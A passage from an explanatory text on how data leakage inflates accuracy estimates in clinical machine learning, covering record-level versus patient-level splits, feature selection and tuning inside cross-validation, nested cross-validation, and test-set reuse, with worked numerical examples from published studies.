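Saeb and colleagues compared the two kinds of split on smartphone data from 30 people who sat, stood, lay down, walked, and climbed and descended stairs. A random forest classified the activity from 561 features of the phone's motion. With a record-level split, its error was 2% with data from two people and did not change as more people were added. With a person-level split, the error was 27% when the model trained on one person and was tested on another, and about 7% when it trained on 29 people.

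Unlike in a diagnostic task, knowing the person did not reveal the answer, because everyone performed all six activities. The record-level split still lowered the measured error, because the training data showed how each person in the test set climbed stairs. It also hid the benefit of recruiting more people, since the error was already 2% with two participants.

Saeb and colleagues simulated people's records using a disease effect, a random offset for each person and random variation between records, then checked the error estimates against ten new simulated people. With few people in the simulation, larger personal offsets made new people much harder to diagnose but left the record-level error estimate low. The person-level estimate stayed close to the true error.

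They also reviewed 62 papers that used wearable or smartphone data for clinical predictions, and found that 28 split by record. Among the 47 papers that gave a usable accuracy, the median error was 5.6% with record-level splits and 13.0% with person-level splits. The papers dealt with different diseases and datasets, so the split may not explain the whole difference. The two groups were cited about equally often, with medians of 9.0 and 10.5 citations.

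Tougui, Jilbab and El Mhamdi, in *Impact of the Choice of Cross-Validation Techniques*, compared ways of splitting the same dataset. They took two voice recordings from each mPower participant they selected, 4,926 in all, and trained a support-vector machine and a random forest to detect Parkinson's disease. They set aside a third of the people before cross-validating on the rest. The support-vector machine's accuracy was about 73.5% under three versions of record-level cross-validation and 62% to 63% under three person-level versions. Splitting by record therefore raised the accuracy estimate by about 11 points, even with only two recordings per person.

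Compared with results on the held-out people, the record-level figures were about 20 points too high for the support-vector machine and more than 25 points too high for the random forest. The person-level figures were about 10 and 3 points too high, respectively. The held-out group had about 800 people, so chance is unlikely to explain a 10-point gap. The researchers tuned both models with a random search, which may also have inflated the figures.

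They then repeated the experiment with a held-out set split by record. This time record-level cross-validation agreed with the held-out result to within one or two points. A team that split by record for both would have seen the two estimates agree, although both were wrong.

### Voices and severity scores in Parkinson's disease

In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis tested how much of the accuracy in Parkinson's research comes from the way researchers split their data. One of their datasets is a public collection of 195 voice recordings from 32 people, 24 of whom have the disease. Chaibub Neto and colleagues had already used their shuffling test to show that models recognise individual speakers in this collection.

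Datta and Miranda Soberanis used a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients and tuned it inside each training part. The results depended on the split:

| Split | AUC |
|---|---|
| Recordings, random 70/30, 20 times | 0.892 |
| Recordings, five-fold cross-validation, 10 times | 0.892 |
| People, five-fold cross-validation, one division | 0.780 |
| People, five-fold cross-validation, 10 different divisions | 0.693 |

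Replacing the single split with cross-validation made no difference when the researchers split by recording. Both methods left most of each person's recordings in the training set, so both measured how well the model performs on people it was trained on. Splitting by person lowered the AUC by 0.2, with the same data, model and number of folds.

The 0.693 may be slightly too low because it comes from pooled predictions. Pooling can bias an AUC downwards when the folds contain different shares of sick people, and eight healthy people cannot be divided evenly among five folds. Averaging the AUCs of the folds gives 0.723 for the split by person and 0.899 for the split by recording, a difference of about 0.18. The single split by person was lucky, since its 0.780 is above the 0.723 average. A random forest reached 0.829 on the same single split, which is still below the result of splitting by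 recording. The recordings seem to contain some information about the disease, but much less than an AUC of 0.89 suggests.

The same error appears in the other dataset, where the model had to predict each patient's numerical score on a standard scale of symptom severity. The dataset has 5,875 recordings that 42 Parkinson's patients made at home, about 140 each. The researchers measured success with R², the share of the variation in scores that the model explains. Predicting the average score for everybody gives an R² of about 0, and a worse model has a negative R².

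Record-level cross-validation gave an R² of 0.105, with a standard deviation of 0.006. Patient-level cross-validation gave −0.037, with a standard deviation of 0.085, and a random forest did much worse (−0.483). Across several patient-level splits, the model's predictions were off by 9.12 points on average, compared with 8.91 points for always predicting the training patients' average score. The leaky record-level result was better and apparently more precise because every fold contained recordings from the same 42 people.

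Datta and Miranda Soberanis conclude that the record-level model had mostly learned who each patient was. Their evidence is that the patient-level model relied mainly on age, which differs between patients but hardly changes within one patient's recordings. This evidence is indirect because they examined the patient-level model, not the record-level one.

### Leukaemia cells under the microscope

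Image datasets have the same weakness when each patient supplies many images. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (Albzour, 2026) uses a public set of 10,661 images of single blood cells from 73 people, where the task is to tell leukaemia cells from normal ones. Images of one person's cells share the slide's staining and lighting, so a model can learn those instead of the cell's shape.

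Albzour converted each picture into numerical features with a neural network trained on ordinary photographs, and fitted two standard classifiers to them. The classifiers' AUCs were 0.920 and 0.916 with random folds of images, and 0.880 and 0.878 with folds that kept each person's cells together. Random folds inflated the AUCs by about 0.04, much less than in the voice data, possibly because Albzour did not train the network itself on the cell images. A network that adapts to the images could learn more about individual patients, and Albzour expects a larger gap in that case but did not test it.

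Several earlier studies of this dataset split the images at random, and one reported an accuracy of 97.9%. Albzour's best model, a neural network trained on the cell images, had an accuracy of 81.8% on 1,867 images from 28 people who were not in the training data. Leakage probably explains part of the difference, but the studies also used different models. Other studies that split by image reported accuracies of 86% and 91%, so splitting this way did not always produce near-perfect results.

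The two standard classifiers also performed worse on the 28 other people. Their AUCs were 0.744 and 0.781, about 0.10 to 0.14 lower than in patient-level cross-validation, a larger difference than the leakage had caused. The test images came from a later phase of the contest for which the dataset was made, so they may differ from the training images. A test on 28 people is also imprecise. Even the best model's confidence interval, calculated with patients as the sampling unit, ran from 0.77 to 0.93.

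### Duplicate rows

Duplicate rows for a patient cause the same leak, even if the study took only one measurement from each person. Suppose the hospital team's file contains every patient twice, 240 rows in all, and the team runs five-fold cross-validation on the rows. A test row then has its copy in the training data about 80% of the time. A flexible model that memorises its training rows gets all those test rows right. If its true accuracy is 75%, it gets three quarters of the remaining 20% right, and the cross-validated accuracy is about 95%.

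Copies can enter a file when someone merges two versions of a dataset, or when a team copies cases of the rarer class to balance the classes before splitting. Exact copies are easy to find by comparing rows, but a patient who came back a month later is harder to find because the new row has slightly different values. *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation* points out that health records contain measurements at irregular intervals and in different numbers for each person. The team therefore needs a patient identifier for every row, and should delete exact copies and group the remaining rows by patient before splitting. Data from both eyes of one patient also belong on the same side of the split, as Baygin and colleagues note.

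A file without patient identifiers can't support a patient-level split, and the team should then not claim that its accuracy applies to new patients.

### The case for record-level splits

Max Little, a mathematician who reviewed the paper by Saeb and colleagues, disagreed with their recommendation. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) contains his objections, a second reviewer's view and a reply from Saeb's team.

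Little assumes that records are independent draws from a mixture of clusters, one for each person. A random split of the records then gives training and test parts with the same distribution, as the theory of cross-validation requires. Splitting by person violates this requirement because the test part contains clusters that are missing from the training part. The model may then perform badly for lack of relevant data, and its low score would be a poor measure of its real ability. Little used the home recordings of Parkinson's patients that Datta and Miranda Soberanis later analysed as an example. Each patient's distribution of one voice feature differed from that of the other patients, while successive recordings of the same patient were almost uncorrelated.

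The argument is valid if future records will come from the same clusters, that is, the same people. A new patient is a new cluster, so the mismatch between training and test data that Little sees as a defect of the patient-level split will also occur in the clinic. Chaibub Neto and colleagues did find signs that models trained on a subset of people lacked relevant data, and they recommend recruiting more people to solve this. But the lack of data cannot explain why shuffled diagnoses gave an AUC of 0.95.

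Little also argued that the problem lies in the data and that changing the split does not remove it. If all the healthy people in a dataset are younger than the patients, a model can learn to recognise age, and a patient-level split will not reveal this. He suggested running both record-level and patient-level cross-validation and treating a gap between the results as a warning. Saeb's team agreed that a patient-level split is not strict enough, but still urged researchers to avoid record-level splits for diagnosis.

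Both sides accept that some models should train on data from the patients they will later assess. For example, a model that tracks one person's symptoms from week to week can adapt to that person's voice or gait. Varoquaux, the other reviewer, recommended holding out each patient's later measurements for such models. Saeb's team pointed out that a random split of the records would still be wrong, because the model would train on records made after the ones it has to predict.

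The patient-level R² for the 42 Parkinson's patients shows that the model cannot score patients who were not in its training data. A home-monitoring service would usually have earlier recordings and clinic scores for each patient, so a fair test of that use would train on the first months and test on the later ones. Datta and Miranda Soberanis did not run this test.

### Leaving out a whole hospital

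A model can still use clues about the hospital when the data are split by patient. Suppose two hospitals each supply 100 people, with 80 sick at the first and 20 at the second. A model that recognises the first hospital's scanner and calls everybody from there sick, and everybody else healthy, is right for 160 of the 200 people, or 80%. Patient-level cross-validation would give about the same accuracy, because every fold contains people from both hospitals. The model would be useless at a third hospital. Blood samples can carry similar clues. In another dataset, Datta and Miranda Soberanis could tell from gene activity alone which of two recruitment waves a Parkinson's patient had enrolled in.

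*Leave-one-site-out* cross-validation tests for such clues:

1. Set aside all patients from one hospital.
2. Run the whole pipeline on the patients from the other hospitals.
3. Test the model on the hospital that was set aside.
4. Repeat this for every hospital, and report each result as well as the average.

The separate results matter because the model's performance at the next hospital may differ from the average. Three hospitals give only three results, and Baygin and colleagues describe the uncertainty as very high when there are few centres.

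*Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning* (Belov, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues, 2024) combined brain measurements from 5,365 people at many sites. Its models separated people with depression from healthy people with a balanced accuracy of about 62%. After harmonisation, which adjusts the measurements to remove systematic differences between sites, balanced accuracy fell to about 52%, almost the 50% expected from guessing. Most of the apparent signal may therefore have come from differences between sites, although harmonisation could also have removed some real signal if the sites had very different shares of patients with depression.

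*Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth*, a follow-up on 7,012 people from 31 sites, reports balanced accuracies of 51% for a neural network and 53% for a support-vector machine on sites that had supplied no training data. Both models did slightly better on sites that had supplied training data.

### Schizophrenia models in other trials

Even careful trials with similar protocols may not produce a model that works elsewhere. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, *Science*, 2024) tried to predict which patients with schizophrenia would be in remission after four weeks in a drug trial. This is prognosis rather than diagnosis, but it raises the same question of whether a model transfers. They used data from five trials with 1,513 patients, and the trials all measured symptoms on the same scale.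 Their model was a penalised regression on 217 variables recorded at the start of each trial.

| Test patients | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Results above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training patients themselves | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Same trial, repeated ten-fold cross-validation | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| A different trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| One trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

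Cross-validation removed most of the optimism that came from testing models on their own training patients, but its estimates were still higher than the models' performance in other trials. Training on four trials instead of one did not help. The researchers suggest that patients may differ too much between trials, that the data may lack the relevant information, or that outcomes may depend on details of how each trial worked.

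Part of the fall from 0.60 to 0.54 may instead come from how the researchers chose their penalty settings. They tried 400 combinations and reported the cross-validated result of the best one, using the same folds to choose and to evaluate it. That can make the 0.60 too high even for patients from the same trial.

Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, proposed a simpler reason for the failure: the models had too many useless predictors for the number of patients. They collected 18 placebo-controlled trials of two related drugs, with four-week results for 4,634 patients. To rule out differences between trials as a cause, they drew training and test patients at random from the pooled trials. A random forest with 33 predictors had a balanced accuracy of 0.61. Adding 104 columns of random numbers lowered it to 0.53, about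 what Chekroud and colleagues had found. The penalised regression's balanced accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.54.

They then left out one trial at a time. In 16 of the 18 cases, the result was within the range they would expect if the left-out patients had been a random sample from all the trials. A combination of five models also reached 0.68 on 1,508 patients from three further trials not used for training or tuning.

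These results make it less likely that schizophrenia trials differ too much for any model to transfer. They don't rule out real differences between trials, because many trials were small and had wide expected ranges. The researchers had also picked the 33 predictors partly because they had looked promising in earlier analyses, which may favour their models in the trials they had already studied. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* found similar performance with two groups of patients, 594 with established schizophrenia and 323 in a first psychotic episode. Models predicting remission after three months had balanced accuracies of 62% to 69% in their own group and 64% to 66% in the other.

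A model can therefore transfer to another group of patients, but in all of these studies its accuracy there was modest. A balanced accuracy of 0.65 can mean that the model identifies 65% of the patients who will recover and wrongly predicts recovery in 35% of the others.

### Folds that never change and folds with one healthy person

Software can hide practical problems with splitting by patient. Teams often repeat cross-validation by shuffling the dataset's rows and running the procedure again, but Datta and Miranda Soberanis found that this does not change the folds produced by GroupKFold, a common tool for patient-level folds in the Python library scikit-learn. By default, GroupKFold assigns patients to folds by how many rows they have, regardless of row order, so ten shuffles of the voice data produced the same folds each time.

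A team that reports the average of those ten runs has measured one division of its patients ten times. The results will be nearly identical, which can be mistaken for stability. The order of patients with equal numbers of recordings can vary between computers, and on the voice data this alone made the AUC range from 0.76 to 0.81. Datta and Miranda Soberanis got ten different divisions by switching to a related tool, StratifiedGroupKFold, with shuffling on. The simplest check is to save the list of patients in each fold and compare the lists between repetitions.

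The voice data include only eight healthy people, which causes a different problem. With five folds, each test fold has one or two of them. In a fold with one healthy person, the AUC depends entirely on how that person's six or seven recordings rank against the patients' recordings. If that person is hoarse, the fold's AUC may be close to 0. Testing on one person at a time is worse, because the AUC is undefined without both sick and healthy people in the test set, and the team has to pool predictions from different models.

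Four folds would suit these data better than five. Each fold could then have exactly six patients and two healthy people, which would make the share of sick people almost equal across folds and largely remove the bias from pooling. However, each model would train on 24 people instead of about 26.

There are only eight healthy people, however the team chooses the folds. If the team combines each person's recordings into one score, each healthy person accounts for an eighth of the AUC, so ranking one of them above all the patients instead of below them lowers the AUC by 0.125.

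## Keeping feature selection and tuning away from the test data

Even a correct split by patient cannot undo a leak that happened before it. Researchers often measure thousands of features per person, pick those that differ most between sick and healthy people, and then divide the patients into training and test sets. If they used everyone's diagnosis to pick the features, the test patients' diagnoses influenced which features the model uses.

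### Fifty features from pure noise

Suppose the hospital team measures 10,000 features in its 60 sick and 60 healthy people, and none of the features is related to the disease. Each value is a random number with a standard deviation of 1, so any classifier has a true accuracy of 50%.

For each feature, the team compares the average of the sick people with the average of the healthy people. The two averages differ by chance, with a standard error of √(1/60 + 1/60), or 0.18 standard deviations. Among 10,000 features, the 50 largest differences all exceed 2.8 standard errors and average 3.1 standard errors, or 0.57 standard deviations.

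The team keeps these 50 features and then splits the patients at random into 96 for training and 24 for testing. The difference of 0.57 is an average over all 120 patients, so a random 24 of them will on average show it too. One such feature separates the groups poorly, but 50 independent ones together separate them well. A score that sums the 50 features, with each feature's sign set from the training patients, puts the two groups 0.57 × √50 = 4.0 standard deviations apart. The accuracy on the test patients is then Φ(4.0/2), or about 98%.

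More generally, if a team picks m noise features using the diagnoses of N people, half of them sick, the accuracy of such a score is about

Φ(z × √(m/N)),

where z is the average difference of the chosen features in standard errors. Here that is Φ(3.1 × √(50/120)) = Φ(2.0).

Cross-validation on the same 50 features would also give about 98%, because the data in every fold were used to choose them. If the team had chosen the features from the 96 training patients alone, they would differ just as much between the groups in training, but the average difference among the 24 test patients would be zero, and the accuracy would be about 50%.

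Real features are correlated, so 50 of them add up to less than 50 independent ones. The inflation is still large in real data.

### Colon tumours with shuffled diagnoses

Around 2000, several groups reported that the activity of two or three genes was enough to classify tumours almost without error. One group, Xiong and colleagues, tested its genes on held-out samples and averaged the error over 200 random splits. With three genes and 5% of the samples held out, the error was 10.7% for colon tissue and 0% for two types of leukaemia. But the group had chosen the genes using all the samples, including those it later held out.

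Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, repeated the analysis with gene selection inside the cross-validation and found errors of about 15% and 5%. They then tested the method on data without signal by taking the 62 colon samples that Boulesteix and Strobl later used, with 2,000 genes each, and shuffling the diagnoses 20 times. After each shuffle, they selected genes with recursive feature elimination, which fits a support-vector machine, drops the genes with the least weight, and repeats.

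Leave-one-out cross-validation on the selected genes gave an average error close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. When Ambroise and McLachlan repeated the selection in every fold, the error rose to between 40% and 45%. Guessing would give about the same error, because 65% of the samples are tumours and a program that randomly labels 65% of samples as tumours is wrong 46% of the time.

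They call this correction external cross-validation, because the cross-validation surrounds the gene selection. Each fold usually selects a different set of genes, which may share only a few with the final set. They also recommend a bootstrap estimate called .632+. The older .632 version adds 36.8% of the error on the training data to 63.2% of the error on the people left out of the draw. The memorising program from the earlier bootstrap example makes no errors on its training patients, so its .632 estimate on pure noise would be 0.632 × 50%, or 32%, although its true error is 50%. The .632+ version gives more weight to the error on the left-out people when the model overfits more, and for this program it would return the correct 50%.

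Removing difficult cases can hide selection bias. When Ambroise and McLachlan deleted the six colon samples whose diagnosis was in doubt, the estimated bias almost vanished. They did not find this reassuring, because once a team has deleted every sample that is hard to classify, the error will be near zero whichever genes it picks.

### Parkinson's disease in blood samples

*Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, which used voice data to show the effect of splitting by recording, also tests feature selection. Datta and Miranda Soberanis used blood samples from 59 people, 40 of them with Parkinson's disease. A chip had measured gene activity in each sample with 22,277 probes, short strands of DNA that each respond to one gene. Each person gave only one sample, so splitting by sample also split by patient.

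They ranked the probes by how much each one differed between patients and healthy people, once using all 59 people and once using only the training part of each fold. Both versions used the same folds and the same two models, an elastic net (a penalised regression similar to LASSO) and a random forest. For comparison, they also ranked the probes by variance, which does not require the diagnoses.

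| How they ranked the probes | Probes kept | Model | AUC, ranking on all 59 people | AUC, ranking inside training folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between patients and healthy people | 50 | Elastic net | 0.998 | 0.711 |
| Difference between patients and healthy people | 50 | Random forest | 0.963 | 0.747 |
| Difference between patients and healthy people | 1,000 | Elastic net | 0.997 | 0.797 |
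| Difference between patients and healthy people | 1,000 | Random forest | 0.932 | 0.753 |
| Variance | 50 | Elastic net | 0.502 | 0.518 |
| Variance | 1,000 | Elastic net | 0.485 | 0.483 |

Selecting the best 50 probes within the training folds, instead of on all 59 people, lowered the AUC from 0.998 to 0.711. With so few people, the size of the drop is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.48). But the 0.998 gives almost no information about Parkinson's disease, because selecting the probes on all 59 people would give an AUC of practically 1 even if all 22,277 probes were independent noise.

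Choosing probes by diagnosis is still useful if done inside the training folds. The elastic net performed at chance with probes chosen by variance but reached 0.71 to 0.80 with probes chosen by diagnosis.

Ranking probes by variance did not inflate the AUC, as one would expect, since a choice made without the diagnoses cannot favour probes that happen to separate the test patients. But the experiment is weak evidence for this, because with 1,000 probes the penalty had shrunk every coefficient to zero, and a model that ignores its inputs has an AUC of 0.5 however the researchers chose them. The random forest would have been a better test, because it learned something from the 1,000 most variable probes (an AUC of 0.844 with the ranking done inside the folds).

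Steps that ignore the diagnoses can still leak information about the test patients. If a team fills in missing values with the average of all 120 people, that average includes the test patients. The tutorial *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation* therefore puts scaling and filling in missing values inside the cross-validation loop, and allows only basic cleaning, such as converting data types, before it.

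Datta and Miranda Soberanis also let a random forest pick the 50 most useful probes inside each training fold, which gave an AUC of 0.811. Across the 15 folds, only 19 probes were in at least half of the panels, and five were in at least 80%. The AUC therefore applies to the whole pipeline, including probe selection, and a test based on one fixed panel would need its own evaluation on new patients.

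### How tuning leaks

Tuning can leak in the same way as feature selection. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, simulated at least 1,000 studies, each with 40 people in two equal groups and 6,000 genes that did not differ between the groups. One of their methods, shrunken centroids, assigns each person to the group with the nearest average gene profile, after pulling both profiles towards the overall average. A hyperparameter sets the strength of the pull. Varma and Simon ran ten-fold cross-validation at many strengths and kept the lowest error, as a researcher might.

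The lowest error averaged 37.8%, while the error on 20,000 new simulated people was 50%. A support-vector machine with two hyperparameters averaged 41.7%. Its three genes were selected again in every fold, so tuning alone caused its 8-point gap from the 50% error. With both methods, the estimate was more than 20 points too low in over a fifth of the simulated studies.

The lowest cross-validated error among several settings tends to be too low for the same reason that the best result from ten test sets tends to be too good. Varma and Simon calculate that if K settings are equally good and each cross-validated error is as likely to be too low as too high, the lowest error is below the true one with probability 1 − (1/2)^K, or 97% for five settings. Neighbouring settings give similar models with correlated errors, so the real probability is smaller.

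The remedy is to treat tuning as part of training. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* (2014), the statistician Mervyn Stone in 1974 was the first to clearly separate cross-validation for choosing a model from cross-validation for assessing it. Nested cross-validation does both, with one loop inside the other.

### Nested cross-validation, step by step

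Suppose the hospital team wants to compare 20 configurations, for instance five penalty strengths combined with four numbers of features to keep. With five outer and five inner folds, the procedure is:

1. Divide the 120 people into five outer folds, stratified by diagnosis.
2. Set the first outer fold of 24 people aside, and divide the other 96 into five inner folds.
3. For each of the 20 configurations, run the whole pipeline, including feature selection, on four inner folds and score the fifth. Do this five times, so that each inner fold is the test fold once, and average the results.
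4. Take the configuration with the best average and run the pipeline with it on all 96 people.
5. Score the 24 people from step 2 with this model, and save the scores.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other four outer folds, and calculate accuracy and AUC from the saved scores.
7. To get the final model, run the inner procedure once more on all 120 people: compare the 20 configurations by five-fold cross-validation and fit the best one to everybody.

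Baygin and colleagues give the number of model fits for steps 1 to 6 as

K_o × (K_i × |Λ| + 1),

where K_o is the number of outer folds, K_i the number of inner folds and |Λ| the number of configurations. The 1 stands for the refit in step 4. The hospital team needs 5 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 505 fits, and the final model takes another 101. If the team doubled both numbers of folds, the 505 would become 10 × (10 × 20 + 1) = 2,010.

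The team may select a different configuration in each of the five outer folds. The procedure estimates how well the team's way of choosing works, and the team makes the final choice in step 7, so there is no need to find the "right" one among the five. Very different configurations suggest that the dataset is too small to tell them apart.

If the team selected features on all 96 people before starting the inner loop, the result on the 24 would still be unbiased, because their data weren't used in the selection. But the inner scores would be inflated, especially for configurations that overfit, so the team might choose a worse model.

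Nested cross-validation also depends on the random seed. In *A refined approach for evaluating small datasets via binary classification using machine learning*, Steinert, Ruf and colleagues (2024) recommend repeating it with different splits when data are scarce. They found that the repeated version was almost free of bias and depended little on chance. Ten repetitions would require 5,050 fits for the hospital team.

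In the simulations by Varma and Simon, nested cross-validation slightly overestimated the error, with shrunken centroids averaging 54.2% error on pure noise. They attribute the extra 4 points to the outer loop training on 39 people instead of 40, but that cannot be the reason, because the error on pure noise is 50% for any number of training patients. A more likely cause is the bias that Austin and colleagues measured, because the outer loop left out one person at a time. A stratified outer loop like the one in step 1 avoids this bias.

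### Five schemes on random numbers

Vabalas and colleagues, whose survey of autism studies showed accuracy falling as samples grew, ran simulations to see which validation methods could produce that pattern. They generated datasets of 20 to 1,000 people, half in each class, with 50 features of pure noise. They tested two pipelines, each of which cut the features to ten, then tuned and fitted a classifier. One used recursive feature elimination with a support-vector machine, and the other kept the ten features with the largest t-statistics and fitted a logistic regression. They repeated the process 50 times for every sample size.

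The study compared five schemes. Unlike the k-fold cross-validation described earlier, in which every fold repeats the whole pipeline, its "K-fold" scheme selected features and tuned hyperparameters on all the data, then used cross-validation only to refit the finished model in each fold.

| Scheme | Data used for feature selection | Data used for tuning | Accuracy on noise (truth: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
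| Untouched train/test split | Training part | Training part | Near 50% at all sizes |
| Nested | Outer training folds | Outer training folds | Near 50% at all sizes |
| Only feature selection nested | Outer training folds | Everybody | Support-vector machine significantly above 50% at 56% of sizes, logistic regression at 2% |
| Only tuning nested | Everybody | Outer training folds | Significantly above 50% at every size |
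| "K-fold" | Everybody | Everybody | Far above 50% in small samples, and still above it at 1,000 people |

Later papers often cite this study for the finding that "K-fold" cross-validation is biased, but that finding applies to cross-validation that starts after feature selection and tuning. It doesn't show that averaging over folds inflates accuracy, since nested cross-validation also averages over ten folds.

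Even 1,000 people did not remove the bias, because the argument of Φ in the formula for noise features shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. The ten best of 50 noise features differ between the classes by about 1.75 standard errors on average, so the formula gives an accuracy of Φ(1.75 × √(10/100)), or 71%, with 100 people and 57% with 1,000.

In a sample of 100 people, raising the number of noise features from 20 to 200 increased the bias, more with recursive feature elimination than with the simpler t-test. Trying more hyperparameter values also increased the bias for the support-vector machine, but not for logistic regression. Vabalas and colleagues conclude that nesting the feature selection matters more than nesting the tuning, but they note that this may not hold for pipelines that rely less on feature selection. Varma and Simon found 8 to 12 points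 of bias from tuning alone, which supports that caution.

They also made data with a real signal by shifting ten of the 50 features by half a standard deviation in one class. The best possible accuracy on these data is about 78%. Accuracy estimates from nested cross-validation and the untouched split rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77% from around 700 people. "K-fold" gave higher estimates at every size, often 100% with fewer than 60 people. It exceeded nested cross-validation by less than it had on noise.

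### When nesting is not worth the trouble

Tuning on data that includes the test cases distorts the error estimate much less when the dataset is larger and the model has few hyperparameters. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) compares two ways of tuning a classifier with two hyperparameters on 13 benchmark datasets, whose standard training sets contain 140 to 1,300 cases. In ten-fold cross-validation, tuning once on all the data gave error estimates 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points lower than tuning separately in each fold. The largest gap was on a breast cancer dataset, where the estimated error was 26.3% instead of 27.5%.

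Cawley and Talbot point out that a bias of one point, though it would hardly mislead a doctor, is often as large as the difference between competing algorithms. Tuning too hard can also make the model itself worse. In a simulation with 64 training cases, they adjusted the hyperparameters step by step to reduce the cross-validated error. That error kept falling, but the true error began to rise after 30 to 40 steps, as the settings adapted to quirks of the sample.

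Cawley later helped make the case against routine nesting. In *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, Wainer and Cawley (2018) asked whether a researcher who only wants to pick the best algorithm needs the extra loop. The alternative, which they call flat cross-validation, takes each algorithm's best cross-validated accuracy over its hyperparameter settings and picks the algorithm with the highest. With five folds and 20 configurations, it needs 100 fits per algorithm, compared with 505 for nested cross-validation.

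They tested 12 algorithms on 115 real datasets. Six times per dataset, they set aside half of the cases, chose one algorithm by flat and one by nested cross-validation on the other half, and compared the two choices on the reserved cases. The two methods usually led to algorithms of practically the same quality. A difference between the choices counted as irrelevant if it was smaller than the typical gap between the nested estimate and the accuracy on the reserved half. This standard is lenient for small datasets, where the gap is wide, but no method can reliably tell similar algorithms apart on such datasets anyway.

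Wainer and Cawley's argument concerns choosing an algorithm, not reporting its accuracy. They agree that the flat estimate is too high on average, but it can still rank algorithms correctly if it is too high by about the same amount for all of them. They limit their conclusion to algorithms with few hyperparameters because tuning more of them increases the bias. Cawley and Talbot had already found that the bias can differ between algorithms. They studied a common shortcut that tunes on five training sets and reuses the median settings for every training set. On five of the 13 benchmarks, it favoured one algorithm significantly more than another.

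The choice of scheme also does not change the deployed model, because step 7 of the nested procedure is a flat cross-validation on all the data and selects the same settings. The 505 fits serve only to estimate how well that model will do, without the inflation that tuning causes.

Large medical datasets may need nested cross-validation even less. *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation* used logistic regression on ten features to predict death in 41,121 hospital visits, 4,320 of which were fatal. The AUC was 0.814 with nested cross-validation and between 0.818 and 0.821 without nesting. The researchers had set aside a fifth of the visits, and the models did slightly better on these than either kind of cross-validation had predicted, so neither estimate was too optimistic. The tutorial still recommends nesting when there are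 many features relative to the number of patients or many algorithms and settings to compare.

A flat estimate can agree with a later test because two errors happen to cancel. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a paper on models that predict the properties of molecules from their structure, describes both errors. Picking the best of many models makes the cross-validated error too low, while training on less of the data makes it too high. In the paper's simulations, the estimated error was too low when 40% of the data was left out and too high when 80% was, so somewhere in between it would be right by accident. The selection bias is absent or negligible only if researchers choose nothing or compare just a few stable models.

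If the hospital team had ten predictors that doctors had named in advance and three penalty strengths to try, it could skip the outer loop. It would lose little by reporting the best cross-validated result and saying that it had chosen the penalty that way. With thousands of gene probes and 120 patients, it needs the outer loop. If the team fixes the predictors and all settings before it sees the data, ordinary k-fold cross-validation is enough, because there is no selection or tuning to nest.

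### One test set, many versions of the model

A test set is no longer untouched once the team changes the model in response to the test result. Suppose the hospital team gets 75% on its 24 test patients, changes the preprocessing, gets 79%, adds a feature and gets 83%. None of the 24 patients enters the training data, but the team uses their diagnoses to decide which changes to keep.

An extreme case shows how much information can leak this way. Suppose the team writes 100 programs that guess at random, scores each on the 24 test patients, and keeps those that get more than half right (at least 13). About 42 programs pass by luck, with an average accuracy of 60% on these patients. If the team then takes a majority vote of the 42 programs, the vote is right for about 90% of the test patients but only 50% of other patients. The team has used only the 100 accuracy scores, and no program has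 learned anything from a patient. With 1,000 test patients, the same procedure would reach only about 57%, so reusing a large test set inflates accuracy much less than reusing a small one.

Developers don't change their models at random, and some of their gains are real, but the test score cannot separate those from the lucky ones. Even influential work has used test data to tune models. According to Varma and Simon, the paper that introduced shrunken centroids chose the amount of shrinkage by looking at the cross-validated error and the test error together, which made the test set part of the training process.

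Test data can also leak into tuning before the official experiment begins. Cawley and Talbot describe researchers who tune the hyperparameters on all their data in a "preliminary study" and then divide the same data into training and test sets. The hyperparameters then partly reflect the test cases, even though the official split appears to keep the two sets separate.

To avoid such reuse, the hospital team would make every decision by cross-validation within its 96 training patients and score the 24 test patients once, at the end. If it then changes the model because of a disappointing score, the 24 patients have become tuning data, and the team needs new patients to test the new version.

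Nested cross-validation gives no protection when a person picks the best result by hand. The same limit applies to the 60 accuracies in the psychosis study by Vieira and colleagues. A researcher who wants to try another algorithm can add it to the list of configurations, so that the inner loop does the selection, or can at least count the rounds and publish the count with the result.

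## Stating the uncertainty of a cross-validated result

Suppose the hospital team runs ten-fold cross-validation on its 120 patients ten times. The accuracies range from 78% to 82% and average 80%, so the team writes "80% ± 2%". That range shows how much the result depends on the random assignment of patients to folds. Readers want to know how much the accuracy would change with 120 different patients, and that range is nearly four times as wide.

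### Ten repetitions, still 120 patients

The usual formula for the standard error of an average divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of their number. Ten repetitions of ten folds give 100 scores, so the formula divides by 10. This is correct for independent scores, but any two training sets within one run share eight ninths of their patients, and every repetition tests the same 120 people. If the sample contains unusually many patients who are easy to classify, all ten repetitions will score too high. With 1,000 repetitions, the formula would give an error of about a tenth of a percentage point, even though the team had examined no new patients.

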